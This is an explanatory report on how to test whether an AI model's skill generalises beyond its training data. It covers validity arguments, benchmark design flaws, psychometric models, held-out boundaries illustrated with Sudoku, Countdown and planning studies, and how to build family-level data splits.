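# Testing whether an AI skill generalises beyond its training data, and matching the test to the claim

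## What a capability claim says and what a test score can show

A model generalises when it performs well on tasks that were not in its training data. Tests of generalisation are the main evidence for claims such as "this model can do mathematics" or "this model can reason". Such a claim covers an open-ended range of tasks, but any test contains a limited number, so supporting the claim requires an inference from the tested tasks to the rest. The strength of that inference depends on how the test relates to the training data and to the tasks the claim covers.

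### How developers train and test a language model

A large language model acquires its abilities in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters further, for example by training it on sample dialogues or towards answers that people prefer. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the parameters are updated to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The method suits mathematics, code and puzzles well because a program can verify their solutions.

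The training distribution is the range of tasks and data used in this process and how often each appears. Pre-training and post-training have separate distributions, which can differ greatly.

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the model and pick one. They hold back the test set until those choices are final, because the version that scored best on the validation set may have done so partly by luck, and it tends to score higher there than on other data. Scoring on unseen data became the norm in AI after DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the decision to years of grand promises and disappointed expectations, after which the agency needed a way to tell whether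 the researchers it paid were making progress.

Suppose a developer post-trains a model on 100,000 Sudoku grids from one generator program, using reinforcement learning with checked answers. The model then solves 950 of 1,000 new grids from the same program, and the developer announces that the model has "learned logic".

A single Sudoku grid is an instance. All Sudoku grids form a task family, which is the set of instances that come from one generator, template or underlying procedure. A domain is a group of families that share subject matter. The domain of logic puzzles, for example, includes Sudoku, zebra puzzles (who lives in which house, given a list of clues) and many other families. The claim scope is the set of tasks and conditions over which a capability claim attributes performance to the model. The scope of "learned logic" includes at least all logic puzzles, and many listeners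 would also include proofs and reading contracts. The boundary is how the tasks in that scope differ from the training tasks, which may be by being new instances, new families or new domains.

A test item is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs from that data in a stated respect. The difference has to be stated because an item can be new in only some respects. A 16×16 Sudoku, for example, is a new size but follows familiar rules. The training stage also has to be stated, because a zebra puzzle is out-of-distribution for this model's post-training even though the web pages in its pre-training probably included many such puzzles, which outsiders can rarely check.

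A benchmark is a shared set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Running one requires a harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory during the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the tools, the configuration settings and the limits on tokens or queries in an evaluation's "operational context". If the harness for a Sudoku test lets the model run code, the model can write a short program to solve the puzzles, and a score of 95% then reflects programming skill.

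### What an average score estimates

Let Q be a distribution of tasks: a range of tasks together with how often each kind turns up. Fix the model, the harness and the scoring rule, and let s(x) be the model's score on task x, say 1 for a solved grid and 0 for any other. Then

A(Q) = E[s(x)], with x drawn at random from Q,

is the model's expected performance on Q, the average it would reach over an unlimited supply of such tasks. A test with n items from a distribution T yields the ordinary average of n scores, and that average is an estimate of A(T).

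Freiesleben and Zezulka, who work with errors instead of scores, give three conditions that together justify the estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody can have trained on them. The items must be drawn independently from the same distribution. There must also be enough items for the average to settle near its expected value, by the law of large numbers. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. The Sudoku test meets all three conditions, and with 950 successes in 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of 95%.

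So much for A(T). The developer's claim concerns a different distribution, C, and

A(C) = A(T) + [A(C) − A(T)].

The test estimates the first term. It gives no information about the bracket unless T and C are the same distribution or there is an argument that performance carries over from one to the other. Suppose "logic" means ten puzzle families in equal shares, one of which is Sudoku. Then A(C) is 0.1 × 0.95 plus 0.9 times the average on the other nine, so it could be anywhere between 9.5% and 99.5%. Testing ten times as many Sudoku grids would narrow the interval around A(T) to roughly 0.4 points but leave the range for A(C) almost unchanged.

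In the most common kind of held-out test, developers shuffle a dataset, set aside a random tenth and train on the rest. The test examples therefore come from the same source as the training data, so a good score supports only a claim about performance on more examples from that source. For example, one model might have learned to solve puzzle grids by reasoning from the rules to eliminate candidates, while another might have learned regularities in how the generator blanks out cells. The two could score alike on held-out grids from that generator.

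"More of the same" can also be narrower than it sounds. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were made. Years of reusing the old test set could also have led to overfitting, but the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so claims about which model classifies images better held up on the new pictures even though the absolute scores did not. A developer with two Sudoku models might likewise have better grounds for saying which is better than for saying how good either is.

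### Kane's chain of inferences

Examiners faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A school exam might have twenty questions, but an employer wants to use the score to judge what the candidate can do at work. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed that testers set out their interpretation of the scores as an argument, stating every inference and assumption that leads from the test taker's responses to the final claim, and then judge how plausible each one is. Validity is therefore a property of how the scores are interpreted, not of the test itself.

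*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for people who train doctors, sets out the four inferences in Kane's scheme. The scoring inference goes from a performance to a mark and assumes that the mark captures what matters in the performance. This assumption can fail even in Sudoku. If the generator lets through a puzzle with two solutions and the checker compares the answer with one stored grid, the checker can mark a correct answer wrong.

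Generalisation, in Kane's sense, is the inference from the marks on these items to performance across all the items the test might have used. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam body Cambridge Assessment, gives his term for that pool of items as the "Universe of Generalisation", meaning the tasks that an assessment might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. For the Sudoku model, the universe is the generator's output, and the inference is the step from 950 out of 1,000 to A(T). The word can mislead readers who move between the two fields, because AI developers who say that a model "generalises" often mean a much broader inference, for which Kane has a separate name.

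The inference from performance in the test setting to performance in the setting people care about is called extrapolation. The announcement's claim about logic depends on it, but the Sudoku test provides no evidence for it. Cook and Hatala list kinds of evidence that would help, including correlations with tests of similar abilities and the absence of correlation with tests of different ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide extrapolation into two steps. The first, from one benchmark to other benchmarks, is largely empirical, and here it would mean trying the model on other logic puzzles, such as zebra puzzles. The second, from a set of benchmarks to the ability itself, is what they call conceptualisation, and it calls mainly for conceptual argument. Testing the model on more puzzles cannot settle whether success on puzzles with a handful of explicit rules amounts to "logic".

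The last inference leads to a decision. For example, a hospital manager who hears that the model has learned logic might let it draw up the nurses' rota. Cook and Hatala use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen to show that a sound measurement can be put to unsound use. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that does not improve the outcome.

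The route from test score to claim can be divided in other ways. Crooks, Kane and Cohen distinguish eight linked stages, from administering the test to its impact. However it is divided, strength at one stage does not make up for weakness at another, so effort should go to the weakest. In the Sudoku case that is extrapolation, for which the developer has collected no evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure ends by narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. The evidence here would support "Solves about 95% of the 9×9 grids from this generator, without code tools", but every word the developer adds to widen that claim adds a condition to check.

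### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Published benchmarks often leave the claim vague. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers design benchmarks, focusing on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 and a language model to 522, which 29 expert reviewers read, keeping the 445 that introduced a new or substantially altered benchmark. For each paper, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about which ability it aimed to measure, which tasks it used to represent that ability, how it scored them and what it concluded.

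The first weakness was in the definitions. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term has many competing definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten papers therefore gave a definition that the field broadly shares. For the rest, C has no agreed boundaries, so it is unclear whether T matches it.

In 12.3% of the papers, the test items came entirely from data that happened to be at hand, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Another 27.0% relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's results on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Although the questions are genuine and the mathematics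 is hard, T still differs from "mathematics" in a way that nobody chose with model testing in mind.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84%, readers could not tell from the analysis whether a gap between two models was larger than chance would produce. Ruling out chance is part of Kane's generalisation step, the easiest of the four to support. 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what they said it measures.

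These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024. The overall results would still be poor if the percentages were off by a few points.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, in detail. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, although leaked test items have probably inflated scores over the years. They have reservations when people move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" without explaining how the two connect. The Sudoku developer made the same kind of inference from less evidence.

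### The theory of capability behind a score

Even the plain average involves a commitment about what ability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle calls for AI evaluations to rest on a theory of capability, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference, because anyone who treats it as evidence of capability has already assumed something about how capability produces answers. Almost all evaluations, they say, assume classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model in which

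observed score = true score + error,

where the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Under that assumption, averaging over many items recovers the true score.

The assumption about errors is doubtful for language models. Their mistakes vary systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the rest of the prompt. If a test presents all 1,000 Sudoku grids as nine lines of digits with a zero for each blank, and the model happens to be good with that layout, the layout will inflate every score, and adding more grids in the same layout won't average out the effect.

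Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has other theories to offer. Item response theory posits a hidden ability θ and makes the probability of a right answer depend on it and on the question:

P(correct) = σ(aθ − b),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two models with equal accuracy can then differ in ability, if one of them got the more telling questions right. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single θ with a list of separate skills. In one version, a test taker who has every skill that an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and anyone else succeeds with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

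Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight language tasks, with several phrasings of each question. Classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a higher estimated ability on one of them because its questions were harder. The skill-based theories differed more clearly. When the analysis included world knowledge as a separate skill, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers were the same, because failures at recommending films could then be attributed to ignorance about films. Seven small models are enough to establish this, since the finding is about the analyses and would hold for stronger models too.

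"Learned logic" is a claim about a skill, so it belongs with the last kind of theory, where g is the quantity to worry about. g covers shortcuts as well as blind guessing. Guessing alone would put g near zero, because it almost never completes a Sudoku, but a model that had learned the generator's habits could have a g close to 1 with no logical skill. If all the test grids come from that generator, logical skill and learned habits explain the 950 successes equally well.

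Some researchers will find all this too demanding. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools for iterating quickly, and that an average is good enough if it tracks what developers see in practice. They accept this use but object when people use the numbers in other settings without the assumptions behind them. That distinction seems fair. A team that wants to know which of two versions solves more grids from its own generator can count the grids, but it needs a theory if it claims that the count measures logic.

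## The boundaries a held-out test can cross

The Sudoku model's 950 successes could come from logical skill or from habits learned from the generator's puzzles. To tell the two apart, the developer needs test items on which those habits no longer help, such as grids from another generator, larger grids or a different kind of puzzle. Each of these tests crosses a different boundary, and success on one is evidence that the model can handle that change. However, anything the items still share with the training data might explain the score.

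The main boundaries are new instances, harder or longer instances, new combinations of trained skills, new families and new domains. They are ordered by how much the test has in common with the training data, from most to least, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. A model may fail on a slightly larger Sudoku than those it was trained on and still solve zebra puzzles, because its pre-training data contained many zebra puzzles. The studies below measure distance from the post-training data, which the researchers chose and could inspect.

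### New instances

The developer's original Sudoku test crossed only this boundary, because the rules, size, layout and generator all stayed the same. It supports the claim that the model solves new 9×9 grids from this generator.

Such a test also misses whatever the generator leaves out. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's pattern, A × B × C + D. If equivalent expressions count as one, puzzles with three or four numbers allow 114 patterns.

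Park and colleagues checked an existing Countdown dataset for these patterns. Of the 114 patterns, 18 never appeared in a sample of 10,000 training puzzles, and 36 never appeared in the 1,000 test puzzles. Countdown generators usually build random expressions and keep those with a whole-number result between 1 and 99, which favours addition and subtraction. A high score on that test set would be no evidence about the 36 missing patterns, even though every test puzzle was new. When Park and colleagues trained a model on this dataset, it improved steadily but never became reliable on most of the four-number patterns. For their own experiments, they built a new dataset pattern by pattern, with up to 4,000 puzzles for each.

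### Harder or longer instances

The familiar method still works on a 16×16 Sudoku, but the solver has to keep track of more and take more steps without a mistake. Success supports the claim that the model can apply what it learned to grids of up to 16×16, the largest size tested.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built matched training and test sets for three boundaries in mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators in six areas, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. Each generator produces one family of problems with its own scale of complexity, such as the size of a matrix or the number of steps in a geometric construction. They then used reinforcement learning to post-train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems at a time, and compared its accuracy before and after.

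For the first boundary, the model trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and was tested on higher levels. On zebra puzzles it started at about 30%. Training added 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 at the higher levels, so most of the improvement carried over to harder puzzles. In geometry it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at the higher levels.

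The result also depends on how much harder the test is. On greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% and left level 5 at 3%. Extending the training to level 4 did not change accuracy at level 5 either. A claim that the model "generalises to harder problems" therefore needs to name the problem family and the level. Levels are not comparable across families, because adding a row to a matrix and adding a step to a construction increase difficulty in different ways.

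Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five or six. They sampled 32 answers to each puzzle, which allows several ways of scoring. The results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Score | 3 numbers (trained) | 4 numbers (trained) | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
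| Average accuracy over all answers | 100% | 82% | 36% | 10% |
| Puzzles with at least one correct answer in 32 | 100% | 93% | 68% | 41% |
| Puzzles with all 32 answers correct | 97% | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| At least one correct in 32, before post-training | 42% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The model had almost no success on the longer puzzles before post-training, so the training clearly helped beyond the lengths it covered. The size of the achievement depends on the measure used. Given 32 attempts, the model finds a solution to about two-thirds of five-number puzzles, but a single answer is right only about a third of the time. The higher figure is useful for Countdown because anyone can check an answer with a little arithmetic and discard the failures. When answers are hard to check, a user cannot pick out a correct one from the 32, so average accuracy is the better guide.

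### New combinations of trained skills

Suppose the developer trains a model on ordinary Sudoku and on Kakuro, in which runs of digits must add up to given totals. The developer then tests it on killer Sudoku, which applies both kinds of rule to one grid. Training covered each skill but never the two together, so success supports the claim that the model can combine these two skills in one solution.

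Longer problems often require new combinations too, so the two boundaries are easy to confuse. Park and colleagues separated them by keeping the count of numbers fixed. They removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built on it, such as A/B + C + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce the missing patterns, first the three-number one and then its extensions. Before post-training, the models could already write expressions of these shapes, but they very rarely used them for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Post-training therefore mainly taught the models when to use a pattern.

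This kind of holdout can fail because reinforcement learning rewards any correct expression, and a Countdown puzzle can have several solutions. The model can still practise a removed pattern if that pattern solves any of the remaining training puzzles.

Sun and colleagues found much less. They trained their model on pairs of skills, with separate problems for each, and then tested it on problems that need both. The separate skills often improved a great deal. On one type of polygon problem, accuracy rose nearly 70 points from 13%. Gains on the combined problems were mostly small, around 6 points, and accuracy did not improve on problems that combine greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but the gain shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues replaced one skill with a related one.

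Both teams say they tested compositional generalisation, but their designs differ in ways that could explain the results. The Countdown model was trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles that combined the same four operations in dozens of ways, then tested on a combination left out from among them. The OMEGA model was trained on 1,000 problems, none of which combined its two skills. A claim about combining skills should therefore state whether the training included other combinations. Neither result settles what larger models trained for longer can do.

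Even among puzzles of the same size, accuracy varied with the shape of the solution. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered a four-number puzzle by dividing one pair of numbers by another, it was correct 88% of the time, compared with 61% when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. Park and colleagues suggest that the second shape is harder because the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out what to divide by.

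OMEGA's last boundary fits less neatly into the order. The test problems keep the subject and general wording of the training problems, but the practised method fails on them or becomes unmanageable. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through the cases. In the matching test problem, it counts the words of length n it can form from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Here it is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Success would support the claim "The model finds another method when the practised one fails."

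After training, accuracy on these problems stayed near zero in most settings. The one notable gain was 10 points. Sun and colleagues read the model's working and found that it was still using the old method on variants simple enough to allow it, so those items had not crossed the intended boundary. A tester can find such items beforehand by trying the practised method on every test item.

### New families and new domains

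Zebra puzzles have little in common with Sudoku except that both can be solved by elimination. If the Sudoku model succeeds on several such families, the result supports the claim that it can solve kinds of logic puzzle that were absent from its post-training. The strength of that claim depends partly on where the tester draws the line between families. A new domain shares even less with the training data: only the language, the format of questions and answers, and perhaps broad habits such as checking one's work. If the new domain is mathematics, the claim would be that what the model learned from logic puzzles carries over to mathematics.

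*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tests one system, EmbedPlan, at several distances from its training data. EmbedPlan predicts how an action changes a situation. In a planning problem called Ferry, for example, if a ferry is at location 0 with car 1 aboard and the action is to unload car 1, then in the next state the car is at location 0 and the ferry is empty. A language model with fixed parameters turns the descriptions of the state and the action into vectors, and a small trained network predicts the vector of the next state. EmbedPlan then ranks 128 candidate states, only one of which is correct, by how close they are to the prediction. The main score is the share of cases in which the correct state is among the top five, so random ranking would score 5/128, or 3.9%.

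Planning researchers call Ferry a "domain", which this report calls a task family because one set of rules governs all its problems. The study covers nine such domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and pointing satellites. Each domain has between five and ten problems, and each problem specifies the objects, the starting state and the goal. Together, the problems provide almost three million transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Six protocols hold out progressively larger parts of this data. The results below use Llama-3.3-70B as the fixed language model and come from the latest version of the paper, whose figures differ from those in earlier versions.

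| Protocol | Training data | Test data | Source of the wrong options | True state in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 80% of transitions, chosen at random | The other 20% | The whole planning domain | 99.7% |
| Plan-Variant | Some of the shortest plans for a problem | Other shortest plans for the same problem | States reached by alternative plans | 51.2% |
| Extrapolation | About 80% of a planning domain's problems | Its remaining problems | The same problem | 54.6% |
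| Multi-Domain | As in Extrapolation, with one network for all nine planning domains | As in Extrapolation | The same problem | 37.2% |
| Leave-One-Out | Eight planning domains | The ninth | The ninth planning domain | 9.2% |
| Cross-Domain | One planning domain | A different one | The tested planning domain | 6.6% |

EmbedPlan scored 99.7% on test transitions from problems it had trained on. This result supports only the claim that EmbedPlan predicts further steps in those problems. Some of the test transitions may not even be new, because a step that occurs in several plans can appear in both the training and the test data.

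On unseen problems the rate was 54.6%. The difference is mainly in the objects. In Ferry, 57.6% of the test transitions apply an action to a set of objects it was never paired with in training, although every type of action had appeared. The 54.6% figure also comes from only one or two held-out problems per planning domain. In the three planning domains that Shlomi and colleagues examined more closely, holding out different problems changed the score by 11 points, while retraining on the same split changed it by 1.5 points.

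EmbedPlan barely beat chance on unseen planning domains. The network scored 4.2% with random parameters, 6.6% after training on one other domain and 9.2% after training on eight. Only one of the 72 pairings of a training domain with a test domain stood out. The network trained on Ferry scored 22.3% on Logistics, and both domains involve moving things between places. All nine domains have the same formal structure, in which an action has preconditions and effects, but almost none of what the network learned in one domain helped in another.

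Failure at a boundary can be due to the system or to the training data. Shlomi and colleagues gave the facts of each state in symbolic form to a program that works out which facts each type of action adds and removes. On unseen problems in three planning domains, the program put the true state in its top five 99.8% of the time, against 56.8% for EmbedPlan. The training data therefore contained enough information to solve those problems, at least for a learner given symbolic facts. On unseen planning domains the same program scores zero, because it has no rules for actions that were not in its training data. Transitions from Ferry do not determine what the actions in Satellite do, so any system that succeeded there would need other information, such as the ordinary meaning of the action's name.

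### How the wrong options affect EmbedPlan's scores

The drop from 99.7% to 54.6% to 6.6% cannot be attributed solely to leaving the training data, because the wrong options also change between protocols. In Interpolation they come from the whole planning domain, so most of them involve other objects and goals and are easy to reject. In Extrapolation they come from the same problem as the correct state and differ from it in only a few facts.

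Plan-Variant shows the effect. Its test problems appeared in training, yet its rate of 51.2% is lower than the 54.6% on unseen problems. Its wrong options are states along alternative plans, which often differ from the correct state in a single fact. The choice of test items also matters. When Shlomi and colleagues scored every step of whole plans for unseen problems, the rate was 10.1% instead of 54.6%.

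To see how much the options contribute, it helps to have a method that cannot benefit from exposure. Shlomi and colleagues included one that always predicts no change, ranking the candidates by how close they are to the current state. They ran it on Ferry, Logistics and Goldminer, with these averages:

| Method and score | Observed problems | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| EmbedPlan, true state in top five | 100.0% | 56.8% |
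| No change, true state in top five | 73.7% | 36.5% |
| EmbedPlan, first guess correct | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| No change, first guess correct | 46.9% | 3.3% |

The no-change rule learns nothing from training, so its performance cannot depend on whether problems are familiar. Its top-five score still fell by 37 points, compared with 43 for EmbedPlan, so much of EmbedPlan's fall must come from the test being harder.

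Subtracting one fall from the other would not isolate the effect of exposure, however, because EmbedPlan's top-five score on observed problems was already at 100% and could not show its full lead over the no-change rule. On first guesses, where scores had more room to differ, that lead shrank from 48.5 points on observed problems to 18.1 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that unfamiliarity does lower accuracy. Shlomi and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the 99.7% and the 54.6% as an upper limit on that effect. An experiment to measure it directly would draw the wrong options in the same way for observed and unfamiliar problems.

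The baseline also matters within a single planning domain. On unseen Logistics problems, EmbedPlan had the true state in its top five 53.7% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the rule that always predicts no change and 3.9% for chance. EmbedPlan's advantage over the rule was clearer on first guesses, where it scored 16.5% and the rule scored 4.4%.

Comparisons between systems need the same care. On observed Ferry problems, EmbedPlan's first guess was right 99.0% of the time, while GPT-5.4, choosing from the same 128 states, was right 44% of the time. EmbedPlan had trained on other transitions from those problems, and GPT-5.4 had not. On unseen Ferry problems, where the options were harder, EmbedPlan's figure was 12.0%, and Shlomi and colleagues did not run GPT-5.4. The evidence supports only the claim that EmbedPlan beats GPT-5.4 on problems EmbedPlan has trained on.

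### Why a score above zero is not yet transfer

A model can score well on a test that crosses a boundary without having generalised across it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *DexJoCo*, a set of simulated tasks for robot hands. They trained π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to pick up a tablet and enter a one-digit password from 1 to 5. When they gave it passwords in forms it had not trained on, it entered the right digit 36.7% of the time for "two", 36.0% for "1+1" and 38.0% for "one plus one". These scores could be mistaken for evidence that the robot had some grasp of number words and simple sums.

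For "2+2", however, the rate was 6.0%. The robot entered a 2 about 35% of the time whatever the instruction, and those entries counted as correct whenever the answer was 2. It did this even when the password was a plain 4, a form it had trained on, and got that one right only 11.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a statistically detectable link between instruction and response (p ≈ 0.006), but it was tiny. Normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 when the digit is independent of the instruction to 1 when the instruction determines it, was 0.015.

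On three of the four new prompts, the robot scored well above 20%, the success rate from guessing evenly among five digits. Beating chance doesn't show that the robot followed the instructions, so its scores should also be compared with a baseline that ignores the input. If a policy enters digit d with probability p(d) regardless of the instruction, its success rate on prompts whose answer is d is p(d). Those rates add up to at most 1 over the five digits, so such a policy would average at most 20% on a test that asked for each digit equally often. However, three of the four new prompts had the answer 2, the digit the robot entered most often.

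Baselines of this kind can also reveal faults in the scoring. Shlomi and colleagues ran a control that deletes the description of the current state and keeps only the problem and its goal. Without that description, the system can't tell a problem's states apart. In one Ferry problem, 22,075 states became the same vector and tied for first place. The researchers settled ties against the correct answer, and the control scored zero. If they had settled ties in favour of the correct answer, the control would have scored 100% with no information about the state.

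The score a model can get by guessing depends on the scoring rule. Before any post-training on Countdown, Park and colleagues' largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered three-number puzzles correctly about 10% of the time. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 88% of them at least once. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Park and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly guessing. The same model solved 8% of five-number puzzles before training and up to 75% after, and guessing cannot explain so large a change.

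This is why the third comparison is with the model before training. If A₀(T) is the model's expected performance on the test distribution T before training, and A₁(T) is its expected performance afterwards, then A₁(T) − A₀(T) is what training contributed beyond the boundary. This difference can be negative. In OMEGA, training on matrix rank raised accuracy by 56 points on problems like those in the training set, but on problems that called for a different method, accuracy fell from 70% to about 40%. Without the untrained model's score, the 40% would look like partial transfer.

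Even a positive difference may overstate the skill. Part of the reward in Countdown training was for putting the answer in the right format, and small models often earned only that part. A model that has learned only how to present its answers can score higher on any test that shares the format, including tests in another domain. A developer who suspects this can also compare against a model trained on the format without the puzzles.

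None of these comparisons helps if a shortcut works equally well on both sides of the boundary. A question-answering model might pick whichever phrase is nearest to the words of the question. If a second dataset also rewards that habit, the model will do well there too and appear to generalise. Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, found that the question-answering datasets used as out-of-distribution tests differ widely in whether they reveal shortcuts already known in such models. Because a new dataset may not expose a shortcut, the tester has to name the suspected one and include items on which it gives the wrong answer. For the Sudoku model, that means grids whose blank cells follow a different pattern from the one the training generator produces.

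## Building and freezing a split by task family

Suppose the Sudoku developer wants to claim that the model solves kinds of logic puzzle absent from its post-training. The developer has generators for 20 kinds of puzzle and could train on some and test on others. In a family-level split, every instance of a family falls on the same side, so if any zebra puzzles are in the training data, none can be in the test. The split is frozen if the developer sets it and the scoring rules before seeing any results and doesn't change them afterwards.

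To build a split by task family, the developer chooses a property to group tasks by, merges families that are nearly the same, and assigns whole families to training, validation and test. The developer then checks for overlap and fixes the random seeds.

### Choosing the property to group by

The claim determines which property the developer uses to group the examples before splitting them. If the claim is about new grids from one generator, it is enough that no grid appears on both sides of the split. If it is about grids from any source, all the grids from one generator must stay on the same side. If it is about new kinds of puzzle, the developer groups puzzles by their rules.

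A split can prevent overlap between training and test and still group examples by something narrower than the claim. *FinVector-Market-4B* (2026) describes a language model adapted to financial work, with 22,000 examples of eight kinds of task, such as judging the tone of central-bank documents, doing calculations and building scenario trees. The split keeps all examples from one document, calculation problem or economic event on the same side. Without this grouping, the model could train on an event presented as a chain of economic effects and then be tested on the same event as a scenario tree. But all eight kinds of task appear in both training and test, so the split supports a claim about new documents, problems and events, not about a new kind of financial task.

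The word "family" is also unreliable, because researchers use it for different levels of grouping. In *LeakScale* (2026), a benchmark of generated programming tasks, a "family" is a program skeleton filled in with fresh values. Each of its two domains has 32 skeletons and 1,024 families built from them. A random split of those families would put nearly every skeleton on both sides of the split. A developer who wants to claim that a model handles new kinds of program would have to group by skeleton.

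When a claim covers generalisation across several properties, it helps to hold out each one separately. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model keeps a compact internal state that many later computations can reuse. Their data came from three families: relations between entities, the state of a running program, and proofs and discourse. They generated several continuations from each opening text and kept them all in the same part of the split. They held out four operations in each family, all two- and three-step sequences of operations, and two of six templates. In a further test, they trained on two families and evaluated on the third. Performance degraded least on the held-out operations, more on new sequences and templates, and most on the new family. A single average over a mixed test set would have hidden this order.

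Ma and colleagues also call their conclusion "explicitly conditional on the candidate architectures, interventions, and held-out futures", where "futures" are the operations that might follow a given text. The Sudoku developer could similarly name the held-out puzzles in the claim.

### Merging families that are nearly the same

Two generators with different names can produce almost the same puzzles. For example, one might make Sudoku with digits and the other with letters. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the split tests whether the skill transfers to new symbols rather than to a new task family.

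Benchmarks often contain such relatives by design. *WebPageBench* (2026), a set of tasks for AI systems that operate web pages, includes 87 variants of 25 original tasks. Most variants change a single control, such as the way a hotel site asks for a date. The hotel tasks consist of 37 variants of 8 originals, so each has more than four close relatives on average. In a random split with 80% of tasks in training, the chance that four given relatives all stay out of training is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Almost every hotel task in the test set would therefore have a near-copy in the training data. Keeping each variant on the same side of the split as its original prevents this.

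Without a record of which task came from which, someone has to judge which tasks count as the same. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with procedures in *EvoAgentBench*. They had 7,326 short descriptions of procedures, such as ways of searching or debugging, used by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. To find descriptions of the same procedure, they used text similarity only to pick candidate pairs. Three language models then judged each pair separately. Pairs that all three approved were merged, and domain experts decided the rest. To count as the same, two procedures had to apply in the same situations and work in the same way. A shared topic or a common verb such as "search" was not enough. Merging reduced the 7,326 descriptions to 170 procedures.

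Similarity can also form chains. Puzzle A may be nearly the same as B, and B nearly the same as C, while A and C have little in common. Gao and colleagues split such chains because they wanted each group to describe one procedure precisely. But if A is in training and C is in the test, B causes leakage wherever it goes, because it has a near-copy on the other side. To prevent this, a developer can keep all three together or discard B. Discarding is sometimes better, since a few puzzles like B can join most of a collection into one group and leave nothing to split.

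### Assigning families and checking for overlap

The developer should assign task families to the splits at random, because a developer who picks the test families by hand may favour those that resemble the training set. One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. *FinVector-Market-4B* applies one to each group's name, with a fixed seed, and uses the result to send about 80% of groups to training and 10% each to validation and test. An example added later to an existing group automatically goes into the same split as the rest of that group.

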